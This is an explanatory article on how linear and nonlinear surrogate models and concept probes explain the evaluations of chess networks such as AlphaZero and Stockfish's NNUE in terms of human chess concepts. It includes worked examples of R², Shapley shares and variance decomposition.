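# Linear and nonlinear probes for explaining chess network evaluations with human concepts

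## What are chess value networks, concept labels and probes?

A chess program usually consists of a search, which looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function, which gives each position the search reaches a number for how good it is. For decades programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand, using concepts any club player would recognise: material (the worth of the pieces still on the board), mobility, king safety and pawn structure. The strongest programs now use a neural network instead, a large formula with settings learned from millions of positions. Programs play better with these networks than they did with hand-written functions, but the networks don't directly show how much of an evaluation such as +0.4 comes from king safety and how much from pawn structure.

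Researchers try to supply the breakdown afterwards by computing human concepts for many positions, fitting a statistical model that relates them to the network's evaluations, and checking how much of the evaluations the model explains. The simplest model adds up the concepts with fixed weights and leaves a sizeable part unexplained. More flexible models leave less unexplained, which could have more than one cause.

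### Three value networks

A value network is a neural network, or part of one, that outputs a single number for how good a chess position is. Most work on human concepts in chess networks is about AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish's NNUE, which have quite different architectures.

AlphaZero is DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which learned by playing against itself, without seeing human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied a version whose main body is a chain of 20 residual blocks. Each block runs small filters over neighbouring squares and adds the result to its input. Its output is 256 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all. Two "heads" use the output of the last block. The policy head gives each possible move a probability, and the value head outputs one number between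 −1 (a certain loss for the side to move) and 1 (a certain win). The value head is trained to predict the result of the game.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero. It began with the same kind of filter network and later moved to a transformer, in which each square can draw on every other square within a single layer. AlphaZero's filters reach only adjacent squares, so a bishop's long diagonal takes several blocks to work out. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) replaced a filter network of 195 million parameters, or adjustable settings, with a transformer of 191 million, and the engine gained over 100 points of Elo, the rating scale for chess strength. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied a smaller Leela transformer with 15 layers, 768 activations per square and about 95 million parameters.

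Leela's value head outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Leela's search subtracts the loss probability from the win probability to get a single number. A position with a 50% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing therefore scores 0.4, and so does one with a 40% chance of winning and no chance of losing.

NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", is a much smaller network. It was first developed for shogi, and the free engine Stockfish adopted it in 2020. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, only parts of the network need recalculating after a typical move, which makes it fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. It learned from the scores that a search of moderate depth gave to millions of positions, so the single number it outputs reflects some look-ahead.

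Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, describe NNUE as a shallow network in which a shared first layer feeds one of eight sub-networks, chosen by the number of pieces left. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the sub-network's number is the piece count minus one, divided by four and rounded down, so a position with 13 pieces goes to sub-network 3 and one with 12 goes to sub-network 2. In the version the wiki describes, the first layer produces 512 numbers for each side, and the chosen sub-network turns these into 16 numbers, then 32, then the final score. A single formula fitted to NNUE therefore has to approximate eight different sub-networks. Layer sizes also change between releases (a later source file, Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, has a first layer of 3,072), so a result about NNUE applies to a particular version.

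### Where the concept labels come from

A concept label represents a human chess idea as a number or yes/no answer, computed from a position by a fixed rule. The simplest example in McGrath and colleagues' paper returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Most labels are more complicated, and writing good ones from scratch would be a lot of work, but chess programmers had already done much of it.

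Stockfish 8, released in 2016, still had a hand-written evaluation, and users can see each of its terms separately. Mobility depends on how many squares a side's pieces attack, space on the safe squares a side has in the centre, and threats on features such as undefended pieces. King safety combines the number and type of enemy pieces bearing on the king with the state of the pawns in front of it. Imbalance rewards certain combinations of pieces, especially the bishop pair. There are separate terms for passed pawns, pawn structure and each type of piece. Many terms have separate values for White, Black and the difference between them, and for the middlegame, the endgame and a blend of the two. This expands 13 basic terms into the 93 labels that McGrath and colleagues used. One of the 13 is the total, which includes all the others, so a model that receives it as an input already has Stockfish's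 complete evaluation.

They added 116 labels of their own to these, most of them narrower, such as forks, pins, contested open files, isolated and doubled pawns, and whether the opponent could give mate if it were their turn. A few do not quite fit the definition, because they record whether the next move in the actual game was a capture on a certain square, which no rule can compute from the position. Labels with the same name can also measure different things. The custom material label counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, while Stockfish's material term also accounts for the phase of the game and where the pieces stand.

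Stockfish no longer contains the hand-written evaluation that these labels come from. Its developers deleted it in 2023, no later than 13 July, when a programmer cleaned up the leftover code (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619*, 2023). In their note on the change (Next Chess Move, *Remove classical evaluation*), they explained that they had kept the old function unchanged after NNUE arrived, hoping it might still provide ideas for the network or the search, but it never did. It made up about a quarter of the code and added about 2 Elo. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release to rely on neural networks alone.

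Researchers who want concept labels therefore use old versions. Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8 in 2025, as McGrath and colleagues had before them, because Sadler and Regan's 2019 book on AlphaZero's games, *Game Changer*, compares AlphaZero with that version. Pálsson and Björnsson used Stockfish 14.1, which contains both evaluations and so supplies both the labels and the network to explain. In all these experiments, "king safety" means one team's formula for king safety, tuned for an engine that no longer uses it, so a network could evaluate king safety very well and still differ from the label.

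### Concept probes and value surrogates

Papers in this literature often contain two different regressions with similar names. A concept probe is a model trained to predict a concept label from the network's internal activations. A value surrogate is a model trained to predict the network's value output from concept labels alone.

| | Concept probe | Value surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Activations from one layer | Concept labels |
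| Target | One concept label | The network's value output |
| Access to the network's interior | Needed | Not needed |
| Meaning of a good score | The probe can recover the concept from that layer | The labels are enough to predict the value |

McGrath and colleagues drew positions from 100,000 recorded games and computed the concept labels and AlphaZero's activations for each position. A probe for mobility at block 10, for example, multiplies each of the 16,384 activations by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with Stockfish's mobility score. A probe for a yes/no label converts the sum into a probability. Training sets held up to 100,000 positions. They trained a separate probe for every concept at every block, and repeated this at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

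Their value surrogates look only at the output. One version receives the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Another receives six Stockfish terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The formula is

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where the c's are the labels, the w's are weights, b is a constant and v̂ is the predicted value. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, as AlphaZero's own value head does at its last step. It makes an extra pawn count for a lot in a level position and for almost nothing when a side is already a queen up. Chess concepts still enter only as a weighted sum, so it is natural to group this surrogate with the linear ones.

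Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a linear surrogate, a plain weighted sum without the squeezing, to NNUE's output on 100,000 positions. This was a good starting point because the hand-written evaluation is itself the sum of its terms. If NNUE had only reweighted those terms, the surrogate would reproduce its output exactly.

A good score on one regression does not guarantee a good score on the other. A layer may encode a concept that does not affect the value. A surrogate can also predict the value from mobility even if the network computes nothing like it, because winning positions tend to have high mobility. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation and cannot establish cause. In a concept probe, "nonlinear" describes how a layer encodes one concept, while in a value surrogate it describes how several concepts together produce an evaluation.

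### R² and the residual

The usual score for both regressions is R², the share of the variance of the target that the model predicts. Researchers measure it on held-out positions, which the model did not see in training. For a value surrogate,

R² = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²,

where v is the network's value for a position, v̂ the surrogate's prediction and v̄ the average of v over all the test positions. A perfect surrogate scores 1. One that always gives the average scores 0, and a model that does worse than the average scores below 0. The difference v − v̂ is the residual, the part of the value output that a given surrogate fails to predict.

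Take four invented positions and a linear surrogate that predicts 0.2 × material + 0.1 × king safety:

| Position | Material | King safety | Queens on the board | Network's value | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0 | yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | +2 | 0 | yes | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| C | −1 | 0 | no | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −2 | yes | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The average value is 0, so the squared deviations from the average add up to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.80. The squared residuals add up to 0.04 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.24. R² is 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.70.

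R² depends on the choice of positions as well as on the surrogate. If A and D had been more lopsided, at 0.9 and −0.9, and the surrogate's errors had stayed the same size, R² would have been 0.86. R² also depends on what the surrogate is trained to minimise. McGrath and colleagues trained theirs on absolute errors, because training on squared errors led it to underrate the pieces, but R² is still calculated from squared errors.

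Positions A and B have identical labels but different values. Any surrogate has to give them the same prediction, and 0.4 is the best compromise. The remaining error is irreducible residual, the part of the value output that no function of the chosen concept labels could predict, though better labels might reduce it.

### Richer models

Position D has different labels from the other three, so a more flexible surrogate can correct its prediction. Suppose an exposed king is much more dangerous while the queens are still on the board. A linear surrogate cannot express this, because it gives king safety the same weight in every position. An interaction term, which is a product of two or more labels, can. In this example, the term multiplies king safety by a label that is 1 if the queens are on the board and 0 if they are off. With a weight of 0.2, it lowers the prediction for D from −0.2 to −0.6,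 the correct value, and leaves A, B and C unchanged. R² rises to 0.90. Each interaction term is easy to read, but the number of possible terms grows quickly. Six labels form 15 pairs, and 116 labels form 6,670.

Boosted trees find such combinations without anyone listing them first. A decision tree applies a short series of tests to the labels (is king safety below −1? are the queens still on the board?) and gives a number at the end of each path. Boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones. A neural probe is a small feed-forward network with one or more hidden layers. Each hidden layer computes several weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and the output layer combines the results. A neural probe can serve as a concept probe or as a value surrogate.

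These models differ in capacity, the range of functions they can learn from the available data. A linear probe on one AlphaZero block has 16,384 weights and a constant. A neural probe with a single hidden layer of 100 units has about 1.6 million weights, and perhaps 100,000 positions to train on. McGrath and colleagues kept even their linear probes sparse, using a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, because they wanted to measure structure in AlphaZero and feared that a stronger probe would learn complicated relationships of its own. This concern is reasonable because the arrangement of the pieces determines nearly every concept label, so a powerful enough probe could compute king safety from any layer that still encodes where the pieces are. One way to measure this risk is with control tasks, which are made-up targets that a probe can fit only through its own capacity.

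Value surrogates raise the same difficulty. A richer surrogate could leave a smaller residual, raising R² from 0.70 to 0.90, for either of two reasons. The network may really combine the concepts nonlinearly, so that how much an exposed king lowers its evaluation depends on whether the queens are still on the board, and the surrogate has recovered that dependence. Or the surrogate may have learned its own way to predict who is winning from the labels, and its output is close to the network's because the network also predicts this well.

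## How much of a network's evaluation does a linear model of concepts explain?

The text of Pálsson and Björnsson's 2023 paper reports that a linear surrogate explains about half of the variance in the evaluations of Stockfish's NNUE, but a table in the same paper implies about three quarters. McGrath and colleagues describe the weights of their surrogates for AlphaZero in detail, but the main text of both versions of their paper gives no R² for them. The share of variance that linear surrogates leave unexplained, which a richer surrogate is supposed to reduce, is therefore uncertain.

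### AlphaZero's value

McGrath and colleagues fitted each surrogate to 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000. They did this separately for a series of checkpoints, which are copies of AlphaZero from different points in its million steps of training. A position's concept labels stay the same throughout, so if a weight rises between two checkpoints, AlphaZero's evaluations must have changed. The fit chooses the weights and the constant that minimise the average absolute error,

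(1/N) Σ |v̂ − v|,

where N is the number of training positions.

They don't explain why squared error, the more common choice, had undervalued the pieces, but unfinished exchanges are a plausible reason. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take back, White is nine points ahead on material while AlphaZero's value may be close to 0, so the surrogate makes a very large error. An error of 0.8 counts as much as 64 errors of 0.1 under squared error, but only as much as eight under absolute error. Minimizing squared error therefore tends to lower the queen's weight to reduce the error in a few such positions. Pálsson and Björnsson tried both methods on Stockfish, and squared error again gave slightly lower piece values, but the difference was small enough that they kept squared error.

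For the piece-count surrogate, McGrath and colleagues used only positions where the two sides differed in at least one count, because the surrogate returns the same constant for all others. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives a piece value. After AlphaZero has trained for about 128,000 steps, these values settle close to the ones beginners learn. This is striking because AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but the ratios between the weights don't show how much of the evaluation the surrogate explains. A surrogate with exactly the textbook ratios could have an R² of 0.2 or 0.9.

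The six Stockfish terms in the second surrogate have very different ranges, so McGrath and colleagues divided each by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. This makes the weights comparable. In the journal version, which McGrath and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, they averaged the results over three training runs and checked which weights differed reliably from zero:

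| Training steps | Weights in the six-concept surrogate |
|---|---|
| 0 | None differs reliably from zero |
| 2,000 | Material and space do |
| Past 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility do too |
| 32,000 and later | King safety, threats and mobility grow substantially |

In the 2021 version, material comes into use at 16,000 steps, and space emerges late with a low weight. The two accounts are compatible if the early weights were detectable but tiny. In both, material comes first and the subtler concepts follow.

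The weight on imbalance in this surrogate becomes nonzero at 32,000 steps, stays very small and soon returns to about zero. AlphaZero's evaluation may still depend on the bishop pair, which the imbalance term rewards. A weight in a linear model measures what a label adds once the other labels are present, and imbalance overlaps with material because it compares the two sides' piece counts. AlphaZero's evaluation might also reward the bishop pair in a way that Stockfish's formula doesn't match.

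McGrath and colleagues write that material is strongly indicative of AlphaZero's evaluation, but readers cannot calculate an R² from the surrogate's weights. The surrogate passes its weighted sum through tanh, and chess labels are heavily correlated (the side with more pieces usually has more mobility and makes more threats). For a plain weighted sum of uncorrelated, standardised labels, R² would be the sum of the squared weights divided by the variance of the value. The 2021 paper reports an R² of over 0.75, but this is for a concept probe that predicts Stockfish 8's total score from AlphaZero's activations, not for the surrogate.

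McGrath and colleagues wrote in 2022 that sharing AlphaZero's network weights was technically infeasible, so other researchers can't easily calculate the missing R². Even a published R² would have understated how much of the evaluation Stockfish's concepts can explain, because the six labels leave out passed pawns, pawn structure and the separate terms for each type of piece.

### Stockfish's NNUE

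In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson used positions from a dataset that Leela Chess Zero had generated and a fuller set of labels, 13 terms of Stockfish 14.1's hand-written evaluation. Twelve of these correspond to terms in Stockfish 8. The thirteenth, "winnable", lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win, such as those with bishops on opposite colours. The total score is not one of the 13.

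A paper reprinted in Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), fits the same kind of linear surrogate to two targets, the hand-written evaluation and NNUE's. The thesis reports an R² of 0.999 for the hand-written evaluation and 0.497 for NNUE. Because the method recovers the hand-written sum almost perfectly, faulty labels or a faulty fit can't explain why it leaves about half of NNUE's variance unexplained. Overfitting isn't a concern either, because the surrogate has only 13 weights and a constant, fitted to 100,000 positions.

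NNUE therefore differs from the old evaluation by much more than its weights. The surrogate's weights for the two targets differ most on winnable, space and king safety, and all three are lower for NNUE. Pálsson and Björnsson also fitted a second surrogate to NNUE using simpler labels, such as piece counts, doubled pawns and connected rooks. Other things being equal, NNUE's score was higher for a side with the bishop pair, connected rooks or control of an open file. They report only the second surrogate's weights, so it is unclear whether the simpler labels explain more or less than the original 13.

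The R² of 0.497 also depends on the scale of the target. AlphaZero's value can't exceed 1, whereas a Stockfish evaluation can reach many pawns. Suppose a surrogate is 20% too low in two positions, one where NNUE's score is +0.5 and one where it is +12. The squared errors are 0.01 and 5.76, so the second position counts 576 times as much as the first. An R² on this scale may largely measure how well the labels predict the size of a winning advantage, though most players would be more interested in close positions. Converting the scores to winning chances first could raise or lower the R² considerably, and it is hard to guess which.

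### Shapley shares that do not add up

Pálsson and Björnsson then divided the credit for the surrogate's R² among the 13 labels using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain among the members of a team. The method adds the labels to the surrogate one at a time and credits each with the resulting increase in R². Since the credit depends on the order in which the labels are added, the method averages over all possible orders. With 13 labels there are more than six billion orders, so in practice researchers average over a random sample.

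Suppose material alone gives an R² of 0.40, king safety alone gives 0.10, and both together give 0.45. If material enters the model first, it gets 0.40 and king safety gets the remaining 0.05. If king safety enters first, it gets 0.10 and material gets 0.35. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.375 for material and 0.075 for king safety, which add up to 0.45, the R² of the full surrogate.

This always happens. In any order, the increases take R² from its starting point, with no labels, to its value with all of them, so they must add up to the difference:

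φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₁₃ = R²(all labels) − R²(no labels),

where φ is a label's share. A surrogate with no labels predicts the average and has an R² of 0, so the shares should add up to the full R². Using a sample of orders doesn't affect this, because the sum is right for each order separately.

The shares in Pálsson and Björnsson's table are as follows, with the six smallest labels combined:

| Label | Share for NNUE | Share for hand-written evaluation |
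|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Six other terms | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| Sum | 0.749 | 1.000 |

For the hand-written evaluation, the sum of the shares agrees with the R² of 0.999. For NNUE, the shares add up to 0.749, but the R² is 0.497. Rounding can't produce a gap of 0.25. A surrogate whose R² started at about −0.25 could, but the R² would have had to start at about 0 for the hand-written evaluation, on what should be the same positions. The two NNUE results may come from different runs or different samples. Neither the paper nor the thesis's summary of it mentions the discrepancy. In the thesis, Pálsson repeats the table and puts the explained share at approximately 50%.

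The lower figure has better support, since it appears in the text, a figure caption and the thesis summary. But because the figures conflict, it is still unclear whether a linear surrogate leaves half or a quarter of the variance in NNUE's evaluations unexplained. A richer surrogate with an R² of 0.75 would be a big improvement in the first case and no improvement in the second.

Nearly every label has a lower share for NNUE than for the hand-written evaluation, because the surrogate explains less of NNUE overall. Material's share is 0.412 against 0.573, and Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that NNUE puts less weight on material. But as a proportion of the column's sum, material is almost the same in both, at 55% for NNUE and 57% for the hand-written evaluation. The other large labels still differ by this measure. Winnable rises from 15% for the hand-written evaluation to 25% for NNUE and passed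 pawns from 4.5% to 7%, while king safety falls from 8.6% to 2.5%.

Imbalance ranks fourth for NNUE, but its weight for AlphaZero is about zero. Both findings can be right even if the networks use imbalance in the same way, because a label that overlaps with material is credited in every order that adds it before material, even if it contributes nothing once material is in the model.

### What the residual can contain

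A linear residual has several possible ingredients, and R² can't show how much each contributes.

Some of the evaluation that a linear model leaves unexplained comes from concepts that have no label. McGrath and colleagues' six-concept surrogate, for example, has no label for passed pawns. It also has no labels for some of the information AlphaZero receives: the previous seven positions, whether the current position has occurred before, and a counter for the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Because of these inputs, two positions with the same pieces on the same squares can have different values. Other missing concepts may not have human names yet. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* compares AlphaZero's internal representations of its own games with those of human games, and finds evidence that AlphaZero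 has chess knowledge that humans lack. The researchers then taught some of these new concepts to four leading grandmasters. People can't label a concept until they find it, so any list of human concepts will probably leave some of the evaluation unexplained.

King safety has a label, but the label is poor. Its share for NNUE is tiny, even though Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that NNUE evaluates king safety differently and more effectively than Stockfish's hand-written formula. They looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side was clearly better, and found that the formula often exaggerated the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king immediately. In two of their examples, the hand-written evaluation favours the attacker mainly because of king safety, while NNUE correctly gives the defender a slight edge. The surrogate can only raise or lower the weight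 of Stockfish's formula, so whatever NNUE does better ends up in the residual.

AlphaZero probably differs from the formula in a similar way. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of McGrath and colleagues' paper, studied games between training checkpoints before he saw the regression results. He thought AlphaZero improved mainly in king safety between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, and that by 128,000 steps it understood much better which attacks would succeed. A larger weight on a fixed king-safety score can't represent this better judgment of attacks, because it increases the value of sound and unsound attacks alike.

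Trees and interaction terms are meant to capture nonlinear combinations of concepts, such as piece values that change with the phase of the game. How much of this nonlinearity remains in the residual depends on the labels. Winnable, which has the second-largest share for NNUE, already contains a nonlinear combination because it adjusts the score that the other terms produce. Without it, the surrogate would probably have a larger residual, and more of that residual would look like interaction between concepts.

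Tactics also account for some of the evaluation that a linear model of concepts leaves unexplained, as expected, because Stockfish's hand-written evaluation never needed to handle them. When pieces are being exchanged, Stockfish searches until the captures are over, so its evaluation function can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the next capture. They found signs of this in the largest errors of the concept probe for Stockfish's total score. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe's prediction was better for White than Stockfish's score, White could take Black's queen.

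NNUE's evaluations also reflect tactics, even though Stockfish searches as well. In one of Pálsson and Björnsson's example positions, a White knight can fork the king and a rook. In another, Black is a pawn down but wins because a pawn promotes with check. NNUE favours the right side in both without any search, and the hand-written evaluation does not. Labels taken from the hand-written evaluation are bound to miss much of this tactical information, whatever formula combines them.

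The remainder is noise in a loose sense, because it comes from accidental effects of training that another run would not reproduce. It is not measurement error, since a network always gives the same value for the same input. McGrath and colleagues give an example from the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which Black has two main replies that many players consider equally good. One AlphaZero training run gave one of these replies a probability of 92.8%, and another run gave the same reply 5.5%. These numbers come from the policy head, but the value head presumably has quirks of its own, which no chess concept will explain.

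A more flexible surrogate can reduce other parts of the linear model's residual besides the nonlinear part. For example, Stockfish's threats score tends to be high when a queen is under attack. Boosted trees could learn a special rule for very high threats scores and so predict some of the tactical part of the residual, even though no label records that the queen can be taken. The smaller residual would not show that the network itself combines threats with other concepts.

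### Surrogates with trees or neural networks

No published study appears to have trained decision trees or a neural network to predict the value output of AlphaZero or Leela from concept labels. The closest, *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025), predicts Stockfish's evaluation, converted to a winning probability. Poesia and Sampaio had language models write up to 1,000 short programs, each of which computes one number from a position. Some are simple, such as the total value of the pieces, and others are more specific, such as a score for "promotion pressure" that rises as passed pawns approach the last rank. Poesia and Sampaio then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (here 500), on 200,000 positions to predict the evaluation from these numbers.

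On 1,000 test positions, the best forest's predictions had a correlation of 0.806 with Stockfish's evaluations. R² can't be higher than the square of the correlation, so it was at most 0.65. A transformer with 270 million parameters and 250 times as much training data reached a correlation of 0.795. A forest that received only the piece on each square reached 0.306, so nearly all of the best forest's success depended on its features.

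This shows that trees and readable features can predict a strong engine's evaluations fairly well, but it doesn't show what the trees contributed, because Poesia and Sampaio fitted no linear model to the same features. The features also differ from concept labels that researchers choose in advance. In the more successful of their two methods, the program repeatedly finds the group of positions with the largest total error and prompts the language model for new features to split it. This is a way to build a good evaluation function, but it may have little to do with how any particular network computes its values.

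Two surrogates can fit the evaluations almost equally well and still differ greatly in how they rank the positions one move away, so the fit alone can mislead. Poesia and Sampaio had each forest pick the move that led to the position it rated best. The forest with the highest correlation picked Stockfish's top move in 17.2% of cases, not far above the 11.4% for random moves. Another forest, with a slightly lower correlation of 0.789, picked it in 33.5%.

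Leela would be the natural network for the missing comparison between linear and nonlinear surrogates. According to *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), the project has released a family of networks with AlphaZero's architecture, including training checkpoints. Anyone with Stockfish 8's labels could fit a linear surrogate and boosted trees to the same positions and report both R² values.

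## What would it mean for concepts to combine nonlinearly?

A linear surrogate makes errors when concepts interact, as king safety and the presence of queens did in the earlier example, or when a single concept has a nonlinear effect, such as a second bishop adding more than the first. A nonlinear surrogate can capture both, but it can't recover information that the labels leave out. Some algebra separates these two sources of error.

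### Three parts of the variance

Write v for the network's value and c for a position's full list of concept labels. Put all positions with identical labels into one group. The group's average value, μ(c) = E[v | c], is the best prediction any function of the labels can make, if errors count by their squares. Write ℓ(c) for the best linear prediction. Each value is then a sum of three terms:

v = ℓ(c) + [μ(c) − ℓ(c)] + [v − μ(c)].

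The law of total variance says that the variance of v is the variance between the group averages plus the average variance within the groups:

Var(v) = Var(μ(c)) + E[Var(v | c)].

There is no cross term, because v − μ(c) averages zero within every group and so cannot correlate with anything computed from the labels. The between-group variance splits again. The error μ(c) − ℓ(c) is uncorrelated with every label, since otherwise a change in that label's weight would have improved the linear fit. It is therefore uncorrelated with ℓ(c), which is only a weighted sum of labels and a constant. This gives

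Var(v) = Var(ℓ(c)) + E[(μ(c) − ℓ(c))²] + E[Var(v | c)].

A linear surrogate can capture the first term, only a nonlinear function of the labels can capture the second, and the third is the irreducible residual. Dividing each term by Var(v) turns it into a share of R².

This decomposition is standard in statistics. Buja and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations I*, call the second term nonlinearity and the third noise, and the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) includes the same split as an exercise. It requires no assumption about how v depends on c. "Noise" is misleading for a chess network, though, because the variance within a group comes entirely from differences between positions that the labels don't record. If the labels together identify the position, the irreducible residual is zero, even if the labels have nothing to do with human chess concepts.

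Researchers can't observe μ(c) directly, because few positions share exactly the same 13 Stockfish scores, so they have to train surrogates and see how high R² gets. The highest R² they reach is a lower limit on the first two parts combined, and a better surrogate might raise it. The split assumes least squares, so it does not hold exactly for McGrath and colleagues' surrogates, which minimise absolute errors.

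### A worked example

Suppose a network's value is

v = 0.2a + 0.2b + 0.3ab + 0.2u,

where a, b and u are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let a record whether White has pieces near the enemy king and b whether White still has a queen. Let u stand for some tactical detail. Only a and b have labels.

Each of the four terms averages zero and is uncorrelated with the others, so the total variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.21.

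| Part | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: 0.2a + 0.2b | 0.08 | 38% |
| Nonlinear: 0.3ab | 0.09 | 43% |
| Irreducible: 0.2u | 0.04 | 19% |

A linear surrogate has an R² of 38%, and adding the product ab raises it to 81%. Any function of two yes/no labels is a constant plus multiples of a, b and ab, so no surrogate that uses only these labels can exceed 81%, even a boosted tree or neural network.

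The group averages show what the linear surrogate gets wrong:

| a | b | Average value | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

With a queen, bringing pieces near the king raises the value by 1.0. Without a queen, it lowers the value by 0.2, perhaps because the pieces are then missing elsewhere. The linear surrogate predicts an increase of 0.4 in both cases, which is the average of the two effects and wrong in each case.

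These percentages depend on the sample of positions as well as on the network. Suppose White has a queen in 90% of positions instead of half, and the formula for v stays the same. The term 0.3ab is now close to 0.3a, so a linear surrogate can approximate most of it by increasing the weight on a from 0.2 to 0.44. The linear share rises to 74%, the nonlinear share falls to 12%, and 14% is irreducible. A researcher who sampled mainly openings could therefore conclude that the network is nearly linear, while one who included more endgames could conclude that it is far from linear.

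Buja and colleagues state the general rule that the best linear weights depend on how the labels are distributed if μ(c) is nonlinear, but not if it is linear. They add that a linear fit looks better over a narrow range of inputs. McGrath and colleagues sampled recorded games, while Pálsson and Björnsson sampled positions that Leela had generated, so the two groups' surrogates could have different weights even if both groups had studied the same network.

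### Interactions in Stockfish's hand-written formulas

Chess programmers found reasons to multiply concepts long before anyone tried to explain a neural network. In Stoesser's 2010 forum thread *Stockfish - material balance/imbalance evaluation*, Ralph Stoesser asked what the engine's imbalance formula did. Tord Romstad, who had devised it, replied in the thread that the piece values beginners learn form a linear function of ten piece counts, and that such a function cannot express the bishop pair. If B and b are the numbers of White and Black bishops, the term

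0.25 × [B(B − 1) − b(b − 1)]

can, because B(B − 1) is 0 for one bishop and 2 for two. The pair is then worth an extra half pawn. Romstad's other example raises a knight's value by 0.05 for each enemy pawn, using products of knight and pawn counts. He generalised this to a formula with a coefficient for every pair of piece types.

Where the bishop pair bonus falls in the three-part split depends on the labels. If the bishop counts B and b are separate labels, the bonus is a curve in each. McGrath and colleagues' piece-count surrogate receives only the difference B − b, which is 1 both for two bishops against one and for one against none. A side has the bishop pair only in the first case, but no surrogate can distinguish the cases using that label, so the bonus falls at least partly into the irreducible residual.

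In a 2022 copy of Stockfish's *material.cpp*, the tuned middlegame bonus for the bishop pair starts at about 89 of the engine's internal units, rises by about 6 for each friendly pawn and falls by about 13 if the same side has a queen. A knight gains about 16 units for each friendly pawn, and a bishop about 7. These interactions were hard to tune and brought only a small gain, which the Stockfish developer Joona Kiiski put at perhaps 15 Elo in Stoesser's thread. The Elo gain doesn't establish how much of the variance they account for, since a term can matter in close games and still add little to an R² that depends mostly on large material advantages.

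Stockfish's formula for king attacks is steeper. It counts the pieces that attack the squares around the king, adds up their weights and multiplies the two numbers. In a 2022 copy of its *evaluate.cpp*, a rook has weight 45 and a knight 76, so each contributes that amount alone. Together they contribute 2 × 121 = 242, twice the sum of their separate contributions. Adding a bishop with weight 46 raises this to 3 × 167 = 501. Stockfish adds this product to other signs of danger, subtracts 873 if the attacker has no queen, then squares the total and divides by a constant to get the middlegame penalty. If the danger before the queen adjustment is 2,000, the penalty is 976 units with an attacking queen and 310 without one. If it is 1,000, the penalties are 244 and 3. The effect of the queen's absence therefore depends on the rest of the attack. In code comments, the developers value the queen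 adjustment at about 24 Elo and the product of attackers and weights at about 10.

Two more multiplications apply to the whole evaluation. In the Stockfish 12 source code that Debian distributes, every concept contributes to a middlegame score m and an endgame score e, and the program combines them as

score = p × m + (1 − p) × s × e.

The phase p falls from 1 to 0 as pieces other than pawns leave the board. It can greatly change the value of individual concepts. In the 2022 code, a rook with ten safe squares to move to scores 41 units in the middlegame and 153 in the endgame. The scale factor s is normally 1 and becomes smaller in endgames that are hard to win. If each side has only a bishop and pawns, the bishops are on opposite colours and the stronger side has no passed pawn, s is 18/64, or 28%, so an advantage of two pawns shrinks to about half a pawn. A lone extra bishop with no pawns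 on the board is worth nothing because it cannot force mate, but a surrogate that adds up piece values would value it at about three pawns.

Pálsson and Björnsson can fit this formula as a plain sum of 13 terms, with an R² of 0.999, despite all its multiplication, because their labels already include the products. The king-safety label is the penalty after squaring, and the labels are blended by phase before the surrogate receives them. The "winnable" label includes the effect of the scale factor. Debian's copy computes winnable's endgame part as the final endgame score minus the sum of the other terms. In the opposite-bishops example, this part is about −1.44 pawns, and adding it has the same effect as multiplying by 28%.

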